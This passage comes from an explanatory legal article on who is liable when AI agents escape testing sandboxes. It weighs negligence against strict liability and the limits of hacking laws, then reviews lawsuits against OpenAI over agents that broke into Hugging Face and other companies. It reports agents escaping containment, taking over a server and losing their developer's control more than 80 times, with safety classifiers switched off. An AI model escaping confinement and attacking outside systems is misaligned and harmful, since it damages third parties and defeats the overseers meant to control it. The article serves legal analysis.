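| Danger outweighs value to the community | Outsiders never agreed to be test cases | Tests can reveal dangerous skills before a model's release |

The article calls these "elements of proof", but courts weigh them together, and a claimant doesn't have to prove all six. The third matters most here, because it separates a dangerous activity from one merely done badly. The summer's failures are weak evidence for it, because leaving an open connection unchecked and restarting a test after agents have taken over a server both show a lack of care.

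The article relies instead on AISI's test, which deliberately gave models internet access and in which no sandbox failed. A court could reply that a careful tester wouldn't have given those models open access. The Trail of Bits experiment, in which a model escaped from an ordinary virtual machine running the newest software, is better support. If models come to escape routinely from stronger sandboxes too, even careful developers will cause some escapes, and the case for strict liability will be stronger.

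An economic argument also supports strict liability. In the earlier example, a developer that pays for the $200,000 check still leaves a 1% chance of a $10 million loss, or $100,000 on average. Negligence law leaves that cost with the victims, however many tests the developer runs. Strict liability moves it to the developer, raising the developer's total cost per test to $300,000. A developer that values the test at $250,000 would therefore run it under negligence law but not under strict liability.

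That could be a drawback if the public also benefits from the test, because the developer's $250,000 doesn't include the public's share of the benefit. Strict liability might then discourage useful safety tests along with reckless ones. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes how liability in general gives companies a financial reason to find risks and build protections before anyone is harmed. Negligence does this too, but only for precautions that a claimant can later show were missing.

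A victim suing in negligence has to prove what people did or failed to do, and OpenAI's own report describes much of that. The Mondaq article therefore goes too far when it says the opacity of models makes negligence an "impossible standard". English law offers less room for strict liability. Freshfields says the UKJT expects strict product liability to apply mainly when AI is part of a physical product, and that in other cases whoever suffers a loss bears it unless someone else was at fault.

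### Why hacking laws fit badly

Computer-misuse laws punish people who break into computers, so they depend on what a person intended or knew. The English commentary on Mondaq notes that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a "person", which an AI agent isn't in English law, and that many offences require intention. It concludes that such laws won't apply. This is right about an accidental escape but too broad, because someone who tells an agent to break into a stranger's server has the necessary intent and is using the agent as a tool.

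Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* likewise notes that the basic offence in section 1 of the Act requires a person's intent. Section 3 covers people who are reckless about damaging a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. A developer who wrongly believes that its agent is safely confined will normally lack that knowledge.

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, raises much the same difficulty. Cohen and colleagues think a laboratory that switches off safeguards but leaves a network connection in place could fall under its recklessness provision. But that provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the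 access.

Their two precedents don't remove this problem, because in both cases the defendant meant to reach other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it meant to keep its agents contained. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose program spread across university, government and military computers and damaged them without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car manufacturer sent out a software update that allegedly caused unintended damage.

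Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In the lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Carelessness would fall well short of that standard. An executive order of June 2026 tells the US Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it doesn't change what prosecutors must prove.

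Victims can bring civil claims under the same Act, but it bars claims for the negligent design of software or hardware. A victim therefore couldn't simply relabel a complaint about a badly designed sandbox as a hacking claim.

### The suits filed so far

The plaintiffs in the pending cases mostly avoid claiming ordinary negligence. The advocacy group LASST has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled its cyber classifiers and then didn't supervise the agents carefully. It says it has the right to sue because it spent staff time and money dealing with the incident. Hugging Face, which worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach, isn't taking part in the lawsuit.

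California sued OpenAI on 16 November, in what CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describes as the first case by a state over the cyberattacks. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Unlike a negligence claimant, it doesn't have to prove one company's losses. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state weighs the potential harm of unsafe testing against its social value, much as Hand weighed a loss against a burden.

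According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements. But the state's more important demands are a court order changing OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from them.

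A Florida suit from June, described in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), includes claims of negligence and strict liability. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on the public, so a ruling might clarify what OpenAI owes its users without settling what it owes a company its agents attack.

The California case could also reveal what OpenAI's staff knew and which precautions they considered. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who says a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of the incident. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its Hugging Face records. OpenAI denies obstructing California's investigation and says it has briefed the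 state's lawyers several times. If the two sides settle before trial, OpenAI might improve its safeguards sooner, but much of the evidence could stay private and other developers would have no ruling to follow.
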